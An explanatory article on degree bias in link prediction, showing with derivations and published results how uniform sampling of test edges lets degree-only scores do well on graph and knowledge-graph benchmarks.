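# Degree bias in graph learning: how link-prediction models score well from node degree alone

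## Link prediction, node degree and structural rules

Link prediction uses the connections recorded in a graph to infer ones that are missing. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. The nodes may stand for people, proteins or web pages, and the edges for friendship, physical binding or hyperlinks. Typical uses are recommending products to customers, suggesting collaborators to scientists and finding protein interactions that no laboratory has yet tested.

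Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, gave an early formal statement of the task as predicting, from a snapshot of a network, which edges will appear by a later time. They used co-authorship networks from five sections of a physics preprint server. Papers from 1994 to 1996 formed the snapshot, and first collaborations between 1997 and 1999 were the edges to predict. Another version of the task is to find missing links, which exist in the world but not in the data. Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, point out that researchers usually test both versions by deleting random edges and scoring how well a method recovers them, although a randomly deleted edge may not resemble a future one.

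Link-prediction methods are meant to exploit the pattern of who connects to whom, but *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a score using only the number of edges at each node can rival trained models on common tests.

### Degree

The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. The degree sequence of a graph is the list of its nodes' degrees, and the degree distribution gives the share of nodes at each degree. Real networks often have a heavily skewed degree distribution, in which most nodes have few edges and a small number of hubs have very many. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) describe two causes of this skew in biomedical networks. One is preferential attachment, the tendency of well-connected nodes to gain further edges. The other is how people collect the data, since a gene that many laboratories study will have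 more recorded interactions than an obscure one.

### The usual test

For an ordinary graph the standard procedure has four steps.

1. Hide a random share of the edges, for example 20 percent. These are the positive pairs. The remaining edges form the training graph.
2. Draw an equal number of negative pairs, which are pairs of nodes with no recorded edge. Usually both nodes come from the whole graph with equal probability, which makes the pairs uniform negatives.
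3. Compute the method's score for every positive and every negative pair, using the training graph alone.
4. Compare the scores of the positive pairs with those of the negative pairs, usually by AUC.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive pair scores above a random negative pair. If the positive pair scores higher in n₁ of n such comparisons and ties in n₂, then AUC = (n₁ + 0.5·n₂) / n. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

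Negative pairs can be chosen in different ways. Huang and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Distributed Training of Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, distinguish "global" uniform sampling, which draws whole pairs and is common in testing, from "per-source" sampling, which keeps one node of a real edge, draws only its partner at random, and is common in training. In both cases the label "negative" is an assumption, because some unrecorded edges are real, and link prediction aims to find them.

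AUC also ignores how rare true links are. Suppose 1,000 of a million unconnected pairs are missing edges, and a cut-off catches 900 of them but also includes 1 percent of the other pairs. The AUC is then at least 0.89, but a user who checked every pair above the cut-off would find about 10,000 false links and 900 true ones. Real networks can be this sparse. In the co-authorship data of Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, a random guess was right between 0.15 and 0.48 percent of the time, so they took as many top-ranked pairs as there were new edges and counted how many were correct. Kalyani I and colleagues recommend considering such measures of the top-ranked pairs, because AUC can overstate a method's usefulness when true links are scarce.

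### The test for knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a graph whose edges have a type and a direction. It consists of triples such as (Bob, livesIn, London), where the nodes Bob and London are called entities and the edge type livesIn is called a relation. Each entity has a separate degree for each relation and direction. For example, one of London's degrees is the number of livesIn triples that end there, and another is the number of triples of some other relation that start there.

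The test again begins by hiding edges, but it then ranks candidate answers instead of classifying pairs. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) formally define the procedure in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*. Each hidden triple (a, r, b) gives two queries, (a, r, ?) and (?, r, b). For (a, r, ?), the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The evaluator then removes all other entities already known to be correct. If Alice speaks both Dutch and English and the hidden triple concerns Dutch, the evaluator removes English so that the model isn't penalized for scoring it above Dutch. The rank of the right answer is 1 plus the number of remaining entities with a higher score. Under this definition, a tied answer takes the best place in its tie, so a model that gave every entity the same score would rank the right answer first on every query. Implementations therefore need a different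 rule for ties.

Two averages over all queries summarize the ranks:

- hits@k is the share of queries whose right answer has rank k or better, with k usually 1, 3 or 10.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank.

For three queries with ranks 1, 4 and 20, hits@10 is 2/3 and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.43. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Dropping from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while dropping from 10 to 11 lowers it by less than 0.01.

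How to interpret these figures depends heavily on the number of candidates. FB15k-237, a standard benchmark, has 14,541 entities, so random guessing gives a hits@10 of roughly 0.07 percent. To save computation, some tests rank the answer against only a small sample of entities. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) uses 50 random entities per query and repeats the draw five times. Including the answer, that makes 51 candidates, so guessing gives a hits@10 of about 20 percent. Researchers apply the same two metrics to ordinary graphs by ranking each positive pair among a set of negative pairs, as *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) describes.

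### Five simple scores

Before neural networks, researchers scored pairs of nodes with short formulas, which remain the usual baselines. In these formulas, Γ(x) is the set of neighbors of node x, k(x) is the degree of x, and |S| is the size of a set S.

- Common neighbors: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|, the number of nodes that have an edge to both x and y.
- Jaccard coefficient: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)| / |Γ(x) ∪ Γ(y)|, the common neighbors as a share of all nodes adjacent to x or y.
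- Adamic–Adar: the sum of 1/log k(z) over all common neighbors z.
- Resource allocation: the sum of 1/k(z) over all common neighbors z.
- Preferential attachment score: k(x)·k(y), the product of the two degrees.

For example, suppose x has three neighbors and y has two, both of which are also neighbors of x. One of these shared neighbors has degree 2 and the other has degree 100. Common neighbors gives 2, Jaccard 2/3, Adamic–Adar about 1.66 (with natural logarithms), resource allocation 0.51 and preferential attachment 6. For two hubs with degrees 100 and 80 and no common neighbors, preferential attachment gives 8,000 and the other four scores are zero.

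Adamic–Adar and resource allocation give less weight to a shared hub because sharing one is weak evidence of a link. Two people who both know a celebrity are less likely to know each other than two people who share an ordinary acquaintance. Shi and Meyer (2026), in *Why Weighting Matters*, derived this weighting from a model in which every node has a position in a curved space. Nodes farther from the center are less popular, nodes separated by a larger angle are less similar, and two nodes share an edge if they are close enough together. A node's degree is used to estimate its distance from the center, and common neighbors are used to estimate the angle between two nodes. For a common neighbor of large degree k, the weight that makes the angle estimate least noisy approaches 1/k, as in resource allocation. If the angle is ignored, the model uses only the two degrees and ranks pairs exactly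 as the preferential attachment score does. Using degree is legitimate in this model because it is one of two causes of an edge, but it carries no information about whether two nodes are alike.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality*, compared the scores on eight real networks. They hid a fifth of the edges at a time and used every unconnected pair as a negative, which gives the same AUC on average as sampling negatives uniformly.

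| Network | Common neighbors | Jaccard | Adamic–Adar | Resource allocation | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political books | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Co-authorship (379 nodes) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Jazz musicians | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| E-mail | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
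| Facebook | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Co-authorship (4,158 nodes) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia votes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The degree product does better than random guessing on every network. It ranks last on seven networks and first on the Wikipedia vote network, where a node's neighbors are least often neighbors of each other. Scores based on common neighbors are weak on sparse graphs because they give zero to every pair without a common neighbor, so they cannot rank those pairs.

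### Node embeddings and graph neural networks

A node embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a node. Training gives similar vectors to nodes with related positions in the graph. DeepWalk, a widely used method, starts many short random walks at every node and treats each walk like a sentence whose words are nodes. It then adjusts the vectors so that each one predicts which other nodes occur near its node in the walks. Its successor, node2vec, changes how the walks explore the graph. To score a pair of nodes, one can take the dot product of their vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) or combine the vectors and train a classifier on the combination.

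A graph neural network computes a vector for each node from the graph, layer by layer. Each node starts with a feature vector, such as a summary of a document's words. In every layer, the network aggregates the current vectors of a node's neighbors, for example by a weighted sum, and combines the result with the node's own vector through a function with trainable weights. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls these two operations message passing and feature update. After two layers, a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it. For link prediction, an edge predictor such as a dot product turns the final vectors of two nodes into a score, as Huang and Lee describe. Training adjusts the weights so that real edges score near 1 and sampled negative pairs near 0, so negative pairs affect the model as well as the test.

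### What it means to use a structural rule

A structural rule is a pattern in how nodes connect that cannot be determined from their degrees alone. The simplest example is the closed triangle. If x has an edge to z and z has an edge to y, an edge between x and y is more likely. In a co-authorship network, two scientists with a common colleague may well meet because they have similar professional contacts.

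In a knowledge graph, rules can involve several relations. A composition rule has the form "if r1(x,y) and r2(y,z), then r3(x,z)". Eiter and colleagues give an example with one relation reversed: if a person lives in a country, and a language has the relation isSpokenIn to that country, then the person speaks that language. Since Bob lives in the Netherlands and Dutch is spoken there, the rule predicts that Bob speaks Dutch. A rule's confidence is the share of cases meeting its conditions where the conclusion also holds in the graph. AnyBURL, the program they study, finds such rules by taking random walks through the graph and replacing the specific entities on a path with variables.

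AnyBURL also learns rules with no conditions. Such a rule might answer every query about which language a person speaks with English. If many *speaks* triples end in English, it will often be right. But its answer stays the same if Bob moves from the Netherlands to Brazil, while the composition rule's answer changes to Portuguese.

In an ordinary graph, the counterpart is to predict an edge when both nodes are hubs. Zietz and colleagues note that predicting an edge from the highest-degree node to every node it does not yet connect to will produce many correct predictions, even though these predictions use no information about the individual partners. A correct prediction therefore does not show how a model reached it. A model uses a structural rule if its score for a pair depends on the particular edges that satisfy the rule's conditions. Researchers can check this with edge swaps, which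 rewire a graph without changing any node's degree.

Structural rules and degree are harder to separate in practice than in these examples. The number of neighbors two nodes share depends on which particular edges exist, but it also tends to grow with the nodes' degrees. If two nodes each connect to more than half of the remaining nodes, they must share at least one neighbor, regardless of why their edges formed.

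### Two meanings of "degree bias"

The literature uses the term "degree bias" for two phenomena. Aiyappa and colleagues use it to mean that the sampling of test edges favors high-degree nodes, so that degree alone separates right answers from wrong ones. This bias in the test is the main subject here.

Many other papers use "degree bias" to mean a difference in a model's accuracy between nodes of different degree, here called the accuracy gap by degree. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reported an early measurement, in which a graph neural network's error rate fell steeply as degree rose from low values. The task was node classification, which assigns each node a label, such as a paper's topic. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, reviewed 38 papers on this gap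 and found that their explanations often lacked rigorous support and sometimes contradicted one another. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) also uses the term this way and compares accuracy across groups of nodes with degrees from 0 to 7.

In link prediction itself, the evidence for an accuracy gap between low- and high-degree nodes is mixed. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Node Duplication Improves Cold-start Link Prediction*, start from the observation that graph neural networks do poorly on low-degree nodes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance*, found no such consistent pattern on two large networks. As degree rose, performance fell on Collab, while on Citation2 it rose and then fell. The metrics may explain part of the disagreement, since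 Wang, Zhao and colleagues also proved that a node's precision rises with its degree even with an untrained predictor.

The two phenomena can occur separately. A model may be equally accurate on high-degree and low-degree nodes in a test where degree alone is enough to score well. It may also be less accurate on low-degree nodes in a test where degree doesn't help. Zietz and colleagues use "degree bias" in another sense, to mean that the error rate in the recorded data depends on a node's degree. This bias is in the graph itself and can exist before anyone builds a test or trains a model.

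## How the choice of test pairs makes degree predictive

In the standard test, every edge is equally likely to become a positive pair, so nodes with more edges are more likely to appear in one. A node with 20 edges has 20 chances and a node with 2 edges has 2, but both are equally likely to appear in a uniformly sampled negative pair. Hubs are therefore more common in positive pairs than in negative ones, and a score that uses only degree can separate many positives from negatives. In their plain-language summary, Aiyappa and colleagues describe this as a shortcut built into the test data.

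### Degrees at the ends of an edge

Let p(k) be the share of nodes with degree k, and let ⟨k⟩ be the mean degree. A graph with N nodes and E edges has 2E edge ends, and N·k·p(k) of them belong to nodes of degree k. Because 2E = N⟨k⟩, a randomly chosen edge end belongs to a node of degree k with probability

k·p(k) / ⟨k⟩.

A node in a uniform negative pair has degree k with probability close to p(k), but not exactly p(k), because the evaluator rejects the few random pairs that have an edge. Dividing the probability for positive pairs by the probability for negative pairs gives k/⟨k⟩, so nodes with ten times the mean degree are ten times as common in positive pairs as in negative ones.

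If the degrees at the two ends of an edge are independent, the ratio for a whole pair is k(x)·k(y)/⟨k⟩², which is the preferential attachment score divided by a constant. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other degree-only score separates the two groups better at any cut-off. This holds whether or not the network grew by preferential attachment.

### An example with 200 nodes

In a graph with 180 nodes of degree 2 and 20 hubs of degree 20, the low-degree nodes have 360 edge ends in total and the hubs have 400. A randomly chosen edge end therefore belongs to a hub with probability 400/760, or 0.53, while a uniformly drawn node is a hub with probability 20/200, or 0.10. If the two ends of each pair are drawn independently, the pairs divide as follows.

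| Pair | Degree product | Share of positive pairs | Share of negative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low-degree nodes | 4 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| One hub | 40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Two hubs | 400 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

A positive pair has a higher degree product than a negative pair with probability 0.50·0.81 + 0.28·0.99, or about 0.68. They tie with probability 0.27, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.82, even though the calculation doesn't use any information about which particular nodes are connected.

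These figures use degrees from the full graph. A real test computes scores from the training graph, where hiding an edge lowers the degree of both its endpoints by one. If the evaluator hides one edge at a time, the products of the positive pairs become 1, 19 and 361. Each negative pair then outscores the positive pairs it had tied with, and the AUC drops to 0.68. The drop is large here because most nodes have only two edges and there are only two kinds of node.

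In a purely random graph, where every pair has the same chance of an edge, hiding an edge completely removes its endpoints' degree advantage. Their remaining degrees have the same distribution as those of an unconnected pair, so the degree product has an AUC of 0.5. Degree becomes predictive only when degrees vary more than they would by chance, as they do in networks with hubs.

### A formula for log-normal degrees

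Aiyappa and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for graphs whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution. This means that the logarithm of a node's degree, ln k, is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A larger σ means the degrees are more unequal. A node whose ln k is one standard deviation above the mean has 2.7 times the median degree when σ is 1, and 4.5 times when σ is 1.5.

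1. Write x for ln k. For a uniformly drawn node, the density of x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²).
2. For an edge end, multiply this density by k, which equals exp(x). Completing the square turns the product into a constant times exp(−(x − μ − σ²)²/2σ²). The log degree at an edge end is therefore also normal, with the same standard deviation but a mean of μ + σ².
3. The logarithm of the preferential attachment score is the sum of the two log degrees. With independent ends, this sum has mean 2μ + 2σ² for positive pairs and 2μ for negative pairs. Its variance is 2σ² in both groups.
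4. The AUC is the probability that the sum for a random positive pair exceeds the sum for a random negative pair. Aiyappa and colleagues write it as an integral over the two distributions.

The integral has a simple closed form. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, here with mean 2σ² and standard deviation 2σ. The probability that this difference is above zero is Φ(2σ²/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so

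AUC = Φ(σ).

This gives 0.69 for σ = 0.5, 0.84 for σ = 1 and 0.93 for σ = 1.5. The result does not depend on the mean μ, so multiplying every degree by the same factor would not change it.

The formula assumes that degrees are log-normal and that the degrees of joined nodes are uncorrelated. Neither assumption holds exactly in real networks. In many social networks, hubs tend to connect to other hubs, while in the network of internet providers they tend to connect to small nodes. If the log degrees at the two ends of an edge are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the same steps give AUC = Φ(σ·√(2/(2 + ρ))). The correlation changes the size of the effect only moderately. For σ = 1, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the AUC from 0.84 to 0.81, and one of −0.5 raises it to 0.88.

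Degree is also predictive when degrees follow a power law instead of a log-normal distribution, with p(k) proportional to k^−α above some minimum degree and α greater than 2. If we treat degree as continuous, log degrees have an exponential distribution, with rate α − 1 for nodes and α − 2 for edge ends. The AUC of the degree product is then q²(3 − 2q), where q = (α − 1)/(2α − 3). This AUC is 0.74 for α = 3 and 0.84 for α = 2.5, and it approaches 1 as α approaches 2.

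### Twenty-six methods on 90 graphs

Aiyappa and colleagues measured the effect on real data by running the standard test on 90 graphs. They compared 26 methods, ranging from short formulas such as common neighbors to graph neural networks, and including the preferential attachment score, which uses only node degree. That score ranked 13th with a mean AUC of 0.83, so half of the methods did worse than a score that contains no information about who connects to whom.

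The degree-only score also did better on graphs with larger σ, as the formula predicts. A mean of 0.83 is about what the formula gives for σ = 0.95. Aiyappa and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that a degree-only method can be "nearly optimal" in this setting. That description suits graphs with very unequal degrees, but on the average graph, twelve methods still did better.

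An AUC of 0.83 on this test is not, by itself, evidence that a method has learned anything beyond degree. A method can still rank low in this comparison after learning structure. Common-neighbor scores, for example, lose points on pairs without a common neighbor, even if they order the remaining pairs well. A method that ranks high may combine degree with structural rules.

Degree alone can score very well when the negatives are random unconnected pairs. Novák, Rečka and colleagues (2026, *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs*) tested a degree-only score on 383 websites on the anonymity network Tor and the 2,067 directed links between them. The score multiplies the number of links leaving the source site by the number arriving at the target. With random negatives, it reached a mean AUC of 0.976 over 20 random splits.

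The structure of this graph explains the figure. Three quarters of the sites have no outgoing links to other sites, while 55 directory sites send 95 percent of all links. About three quarters of the random negative pairs therefore start at a site with no outgoing links and score zero. In a first run with five splits, the degree product scored 0.978, slightly above logistic regression models trained on graph features (0.969), graph and page-text features (0.967) or page-text features alone (0.961). The text model had no direct access to degree, but it could probably recognize a directory by its wording.

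### Other ways of drawing the pairs

The size of the effect depends on how the evaluator draws the positive and negative pairs. Per-source sampling makes a negative pair by replacing only one end of a real edge. The node it keeps is as likely to be a hub as any other edge end, so only the new node differs in degree from its counterpart in a positive pair.

The evaluator can also change how to choose the hidden edges. *Missing links prediction* (2026) notes that hiding edges uniformly at random favors well-connected nodes, and it tries two alternatives. The first picks a node uniformly at random and then hides one of its edges. The second hides each edge with a probability inversely proportional to the product of its endpoints' degrees. If an edge's endpoints are independent, this weighting cancels the factor k(x)·k(y) that made hubs more common among the positive pairs.

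The derivation above extends to all of these designs when degrees are log-normal and the ends are independent. The table shows the AUC of a degree-only score, again using degrees from the full graph.

| Positive pairs | Negative pairs | AUC | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over edges | Uniform | Φ(σ) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Uniform over edges | Per-source, compared with all positives | Φ(σ/2) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
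| Uniform over edges | Per-source, compared only with the positive of the same source | Φ(σ/√2) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Node first, then one of its edges | Uniform | Φ(σ/2) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Inverse to the degree product | Uniform | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Per-source sampling thus weakens the degree signal without removing it. The remaining signal is stronger when each positive pair is compared only with negatives from its own source, because the source's degree is then the same for all the pairs compared and adds no noise. Tests that rank candidate answers to a query, including those for knowledge graphs, make this kind of comparison.

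As a side effect, the last design hides a larger share of the edges of low-degree nodes, and some of these nodes lose all their edges in the training graph. A positive pair can then have lower training degrees than a negative pair, which makes low degree predictive instead.

It may still resemble real missing data more closely than uniform hiding does. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) cites earlier evidence that links missing from real datasets are more often between low-degree nodes, and that methods which recover randomly hidden links well may fail on those. According to Zhang and Zhao, Yılmaz and colleagues found that the bias toward high-degree nodes also persists when the test compares successive snapshots of a network and uses later edges as the positive pairs.

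### Why more or harder negatives do not remove the signal

Using more negatives is a common way to make a test stricter, but it does not by itself make the negative pairs more like the positive ones in degree. *Concorde* (2026), which introduces a new link-prediction method, tests it on three citation networks by comparing every hidden edge with every unconnected pair. It describes this as strictly harder than a test with sampled negatives. That is true of rank-based metrics such as hits@k, because an extra negative can lower a positive pair's rank but never raise it. The difference in degree remains, however, because a uniform sample of the unconnected pairs has the same degree distribution as the full set.

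The number of negatives does not affect the average AUC, as Zhang and Zhao confirmed on eight networks. The degree product had a mean AUC of 0.774 with all unconnected pairs as negatives and 0.773 with one uniformly sampled negative per positive. With degree-matched negatives, its mean AUC fell to 0.508.

Choosing "hard" negatives does not necessarily help either, because a pair that is hard to reject by its text can still be easy to reject by its degrees. Besides random negatives, Novák and colleagues tried one set chosen to be hard topologically and another chosen to be hard semantically. With the semantic set, the AUC of the model that used raw page text fell from 0.96 to 0.82, but the AUC of the degree product rose from 0.978 to 0.989. With the topological set, the degree product's AUC rose to 0.985. It fell only when the sampling took degree into account, to 0.66 with one method and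 0.55 with a stricter one.

### Why precision and recall do not remove it

Another remedy is to replace AUC with precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method predicts. A precision–recall curve plots one against the other as the cut-off changes.

These curves address a different weakness of AUC, which ignores how rare true links are. In an example from *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction* (2016), negative pairs outnumber positive ones by almost 100,000 to 1. Because precision depends directly on this ratio, *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) advises against drawing the curve from only a sample of the negatives.

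Degree can remain informative even when precision falls. In the log-normal model with σ = 1, about 18 percent of positive pairs have a degree product above the cut-off that 1 percent of negative pairs exceed. With one negative per positive, precision at this cut-off is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. With 100 negatives per positive, it drops to 0.15, compared with 0.01 for guessing, and with 1,000 it drops to 0.018, compared with 0.001. In the two larger tests, precision is still at least 15 times higher than with guessing.

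The degree product's relative advantage over guessing grows toward the top of the list. When 10 percent of negatives score above the cut-off, 55 percent of positives do too, which is 5.5 times as many as guessing would find. When 0.1 percent of negatives score above it, 4.7 percent of positives do too, which is 47 times as many as guessing would find.

Measuring precision instead of AUC can still change which method looks best. One of the scores that Zhang and Zhao tested, called Gravity, divides the product of two nodes' degrees by the square of the distance between them. On the Wikipedia vote network, it had a higher AUC than resource allocation (0.94 against 0.92). But when they took as many top-ranked pairs as there were hidden edges, 9 percent of Gravity's pairs were correct, compared with 12 percent for resource allocation. On the larger co-authorship network, the figures were 19 percent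 for Gravity and 56 percent for resource allocation.

A metric that emphasizes the top of the list can therefore favor methods that use common neighbors. Even so, Gravity scores 9 percent on the Wikipedia network, more than 100 times what random guessing would achieve. Gravity also uses distance, so degree may not explain all of that result.

### Distance between the two nodes

Positive and negative pairs differ not only in degree but also in distance, the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. After the evaluator hides an edge, the two nodes it joined still tend to be close in the training graph, often because they share a neighbor. Two randomly drawn nodes are usually farther apart.

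This difference alone can raise a score's AUC. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* reports that the AUC over all candidate pairs was much higher than the AUC among pairs at any single distance. For example, a score based only on the distance between two nodes has an AUC of 0.5 among pairs at the same distance, because every comparison is a tie. Over all pairs, the same score does well because the positives are closer together than the negatives.

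Part of the difference in distance follows from degree, because hubs are close to most other nodes. Hołyst, Sienkiewicz and colleagues, in *Universal scaling of distances in complex networks*, found that the mean distance between nodes of degrees k(x) and k(y) follows

mean distance = A − B·log(k(x)·k(y)),

where A and B are constants for each network. The rule fitted networks as different as food webs, co-authorship networks and the internet. It was nearly absent in one well-known model, the Watts–Strogatz small-world network, which starts from a regular lattice and moves a few edges at random.

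Their explanation uses the same property of edge ends as the sampling argument. A random edge end belongs to node y with probability k(y)/2E, so a search that follows edges at random needs about 2E/k(y) attempts to reach y. Now suppose that the search starts at x and spreads outward, and that each node it reaches leads to κ new ones on average. At distance d it reaches about k(x)·κ^(d−1) nodes. Setting the two numbers equal and solving for d gives

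d = 1 + (log 2E − log(k(x)·k(y))) / log κ,

so that B = 1/log κ. The argument ignores loops and any correlation between the degrees of joined nodes.

The rule gives an estimate of how much of the difference in distance comes from degree. In the log-normal model, the mean of ln(k(x)·k(y)) is 2σ² higher for positive pairs than for negative ones. When σ is 1, the typical degree product is therefore about 7.4 times as large for positive pairs, a difference of 0.87 in base-10 logarithms. Multiplying 0.87 by the values of B that Hołyst and colleagues measured gives an expected reduction in distance of about 0.4 steps for the internet in 2001 (B = 0.47) and about 1.2 steps for a yeast protein network (B = 1.41).

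In their network of astrophysicists, each author has 25.6 co-authors on average. If the degrees were log-normal with σ = 1, two randomly drawn authors would be about 3.6 steps apart on average, and two authors with the degrees typical of a positive pair would be about 2.9 steps apart. But two authors with a hidden edge who share another co-author are exactly 2 steps apart. Degree would then explain about 0.6 of the 1.6 steps by which this pair is closer than a random one.

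How much of the difference between hidden edges and negatives comes from degree depends on the graph. In a random graph with fixed degrees and no tendency to form triangles, the ends of a hidden edge are no closer than other pairs with the same degrees, so degree explains the whole difference. In a network with many triangles, such as this one, degree explains only part of it. Degree-matched negatives remove that part. The rest reflects who connects to whom, and scores based on common neighbors can still use it.

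## How frequent entities raise knowledge-graph ranking scores

Tests on knowledge graphs usually rank the right answer against every entity in the graph, without sampling negative pairs. Degree still gives an advantage. The right answers come from randomly hidden edges, so frequent entities are the right answer more often, but each entity appears only once in the list of candidates. A model can therefore score well by placing frequent entities near the top of every list.

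In a triple (h, r, t), h is the head and t is the tail, so (h, r, ?) is a tail query and (?, r, t) is a head query.

### A ranking that ignores the head

Suppose that every head in a relation has exactly one tail, as with a person's country of birth. The commonest tail is the answer in 40 percent of test triples, the next in 20 percent and the next in 10 percent. A model that returns the tails in order of frequency, whatever the head, gets a hits@1 of 0.40 and a hits@3 of 0.70. Its mean reciprocal rank is at least

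0.40·1 + 0.20·(1/2) + 0.10·(1/3) = 0.53.

The remaining queries add at most 0.06, because no other tail has more than 10 percent of the triples and the best ranks left are 4, 5 and 6.

More generally, let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the tails' shares of the test triples, from largest to smallest. Then the fixed order gives

hits@k = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k and MRR = s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/3 + ….

No other fixed order scores higher on either metric, so these are the best scores a model can reach in such a relation without using the head. A model can learn this order from the training data because a random split gives the training and test sets similar frequencies.

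If heads can have several tails, filtering further helps a fixed ranking of tails by frequency, because each time the evaluator removes a known answer, the less common tails below it move up one place.

In the birth-country example, the fixed order helps little with head queries because each person appears only once in the relation. Averaging over both directions would therefore give a hits@1 of about 0.20 instead of 0.40.

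### How unequal the benchmarks are

Mohamed, Parambath and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Agnostic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, counted how often entities and relations occur in three standard benchmarks: FB15k (general facts from Freebase), WN18 (relations between word meanings from WordNet) and YAGO3-10 (facts drawn largely from Wikipedia). Although these benchmarks include only the most frequent entities of much larger graphs, frequencies within them were still heavily skewed.

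The same is true of newer benchmarks. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model* (Moon and Ko, 2026) reports that the average entity in FB15k-237 appears in 37 training triples and the most frequent one in 7,614. In WN18RR, a successor to WN18, the figures are 4 and 482. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024), Rossi and Matinata studied four benchmarks and concluded that a model could appear to do well after learning only a few entities, because high-degree entities make up so much of the test sets.

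### Which degree matters

An entity's total degree is not what makes the fixed order work. The United States may appear in thousands of triples, but it is never the answer to a question about someone's profession. The relevant count is the entity's degree for the relation and direction in question. Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, call this the tail-relation degree:

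d(t, r) = the number of training triples (h, r, t), for any head h.

Shomer and colleagues turn head queries into tail queries by adding a reversed copy of every relation, so the same definition covers both directions.

They used a three-step analysis to look for the kind of degree that best tracks accuracy. They ran it on FB15k-237 with TuckER, an embedding model that learns vectors for both entities and relations.

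1. They grouped test queries by the degree of the head and of the tail, counting incoming and outgoing edges separately. The tail's degree made more difference than the head's, and accuracy rose most clearly with the number of edges arriving at the tail.
2. They split these incoming edges into those of the query's own relation and those of all other relations. Accuracy generally rose with both counts, which are themselves strongly correlated.
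3. They held the tail-relation degree within a narrow range and varied the other count. Accuracy then changed little, whereas it differed greatly between ranges of tail-relation degree.

The next table shows mean reciprocal rank by tail-relation degree for TuckER and for ConvE, another embedding model. NELL-995 and CoDEx-M are two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Degree 0 | 1–9 | 10–49 | 50 or more |
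|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237 | TuckER | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| NELL-995 | ConvE | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| NELL-995 | TuckER | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CoDEx-M | ConvE | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| CoDEx-M | TuckER | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Shomer and colleagues left out WN18RR because most of its entities have a degree of three or less. They treat the gap as a training problem and propose KG-Mixup, which adds synthetic triples for rare tail-relation pairs.

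This accuracy gap by degree does not prove that the models ignore the head. A model that ranks tails in the same fixed order for every head would produce such a gap, but so would a model that uses the head and learns more about entities with more examples. A tail's raw triple count is also an imperfect guide to how well a fixed order can score, because the tail's share of the answers depends on the size of the relation. A tail with 50 triples accounts for most of the answers in a relation with 60 triples, but only 0.5 percent of them in a relation with 10,000.

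Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with five models on FB15k-237 and five biomedical graphs in *The role of graph topology in the performance of biomedical Knowledge Graph*. Accuracy on tail queries rose with the tail's incoming degree and fell with the head's outgoing degree. Both trends were clearer when degree included only edges of the query's relation. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to queries with many correct answers. Evaluation filters out only the correct answers recorded in the graph, so unrecorded ones may rank above the expected answer and count as errors.

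They also compared triples with and without a two-step path from head to tail, the kind of path that composition rules rely on. When the head and tail both had low degree, models predicted triples with such a path more accurately. The path made less difference at higher degrees, so a benchmark average dominated by frequent entities can hide how well a model handles composition.

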